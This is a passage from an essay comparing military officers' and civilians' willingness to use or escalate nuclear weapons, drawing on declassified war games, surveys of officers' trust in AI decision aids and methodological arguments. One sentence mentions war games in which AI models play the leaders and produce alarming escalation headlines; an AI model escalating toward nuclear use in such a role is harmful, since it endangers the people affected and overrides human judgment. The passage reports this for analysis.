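Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, debated Sagan for years over whether the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous. He replied that officers' habits mattered little, because fear of nuclear retaliation would restrain generals and politicians alike. This is plausible for preventive war, since an attacker has to expect some enemy weapons to survive. But it does not answer Sagan's point about accidents, because fear of retaliation cannot prevent something nobody chose to do.

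*Civil-Military Relations and Nuclear Weapons*, published by Sagan's research centre at Stanford, describes both views about officers and concludes that scholars have not fully addressed which is right when nuclear weapons are involved.

### Nuclear choices in war games

War games are the closest thing to evidence about nuclear use itself. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of 26 games that senior American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. Players explained their decisions in recorded discussions afterwards. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, remarked that the crisis showed how realistic such games were.

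Pauly looked for the reasons players gave for holding back. Players mentioned fear of retaliation or escalation in 12 games, the lack of any military need in nine, and damage to the country's reputation in eight. They raised ethical objections in only three games and worry about setting a precedent in one (Ludvik 2019, *Article Review 120*).

A participant in a 1972 war game reported that nobody on his team, "military and civilian alike", saw a real role for nuclear weapons in the limited war they faced. No one would promise that the war would stay limited if they used one. The organisers of another game deliberately made small nuclear weapons look attractive and low-risk, but the players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

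These records count against the idea that officers use nuclear weapons whenever they can, but they don't show that officers are as restrained as civilians. Pauly sorted the reasons by game, not by the speaker's profession. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of the classifications debatable, and notes that some scenarios are described in only a few words, such as "Poland crisis". If no one would have considered nuclear weapons in such a crisis, the players' restraint is very weak evidence.

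Differences among civilians can be large too. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that in games at RAND in the 1950s, mathematicians were quick to launch while social scientists held back. Students at Stanford who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious than Pauly's officials and officers. Experience in government may therefore matter more than whether someone is in the military. Results also depend on who plays and how the game is designed, which is a reason to be careful in interpreting games where AI models play the leaders. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that those games have produced alarming headlines.

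### Do officers trust AI too readily?

There is much less evidence on officers' attitudes to AI. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior posts. He asked how far they would trust AI that helped leaders make strategic decisions in a crisis, and randomly varied the features of the hypothetical systems to see which affected their answers. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, so they did not support or oppose such AI across the board.

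In an earlier survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, most of the American troops questioned, who direct air strikes from the ground, preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board to a drone when friendly forces were in danger. Remotely piloted drones are not AI, but the result suggests that troops do not automatically welcome machines that put more distance between people and decisions.

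Both surveys asked for considered opinions. Neither tested whether an officer with three minutes to assess a warning would question the software. General Shanahan expects people to trust it too much in that situation. An officer who sincerely favours strict oversight can still accept a wrong answer from the software under pressure.

The surveys also had no matching group of civilian leaders. Researchers have made few direct comparisons between officers and civilians, even on older questions about the use of force. Zwald and Berejikian, in *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?*, surveyed 470 serving American officers and a sample of the public, and noted that little was known about exactly how the two groups' beliefs differed. Nobody yet knows whether a general would hand more of a nuclear decision to AI than a defence secretary would.

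### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from treating willingness to start a war and willingness to escalate one as the same thing. The risk of catastrophe depends on both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilian leaders would go to war in 20 out of 100 crises, and that one of those wars would turn nuclear. If officers were more reluctant and went to war in only 10, they would cause just as many nuclear wars if one of the 10 turned nuclear, and twice as many if two did.

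Whether heavier force is more dangerous depends on the enemy. A quick, overwhelming attack on a weak country may end the war before it spreads, but the same attack on a nuclear power could threaten its missiles or its leaders and give it a reason to use nuclear weapons while it can. The officers' preference for decisive force comes largely from wars against weak countries. In a war with a nuclear power, limits that look timid to a general may prevent a catastrophe.

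No nuclear exchange has ever occurred, so no statistical method can show whether officers' advice made one more or less likely than civilians' advice did. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used experimental games because there were no real data to settle whether new kinds of nuclear weapon make war more likely. The record of non-use is also weak evidence that the risk was low. None of the 30 decisions Betts studied led to nuclear use, but if each had carried an independent risk of nearly 10 per cent, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance of 30 safe outcomes.

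Governments could produce better evidence. They could give the same simulated nuclear crisis to separate teams of senior officers and civilian officials, with the real deadline for a launch decision, and publish how often each team escalated. They could also let outside researchers examine records of false alarms and accidents, which the organisations responsible have so far largely kept to themselves.
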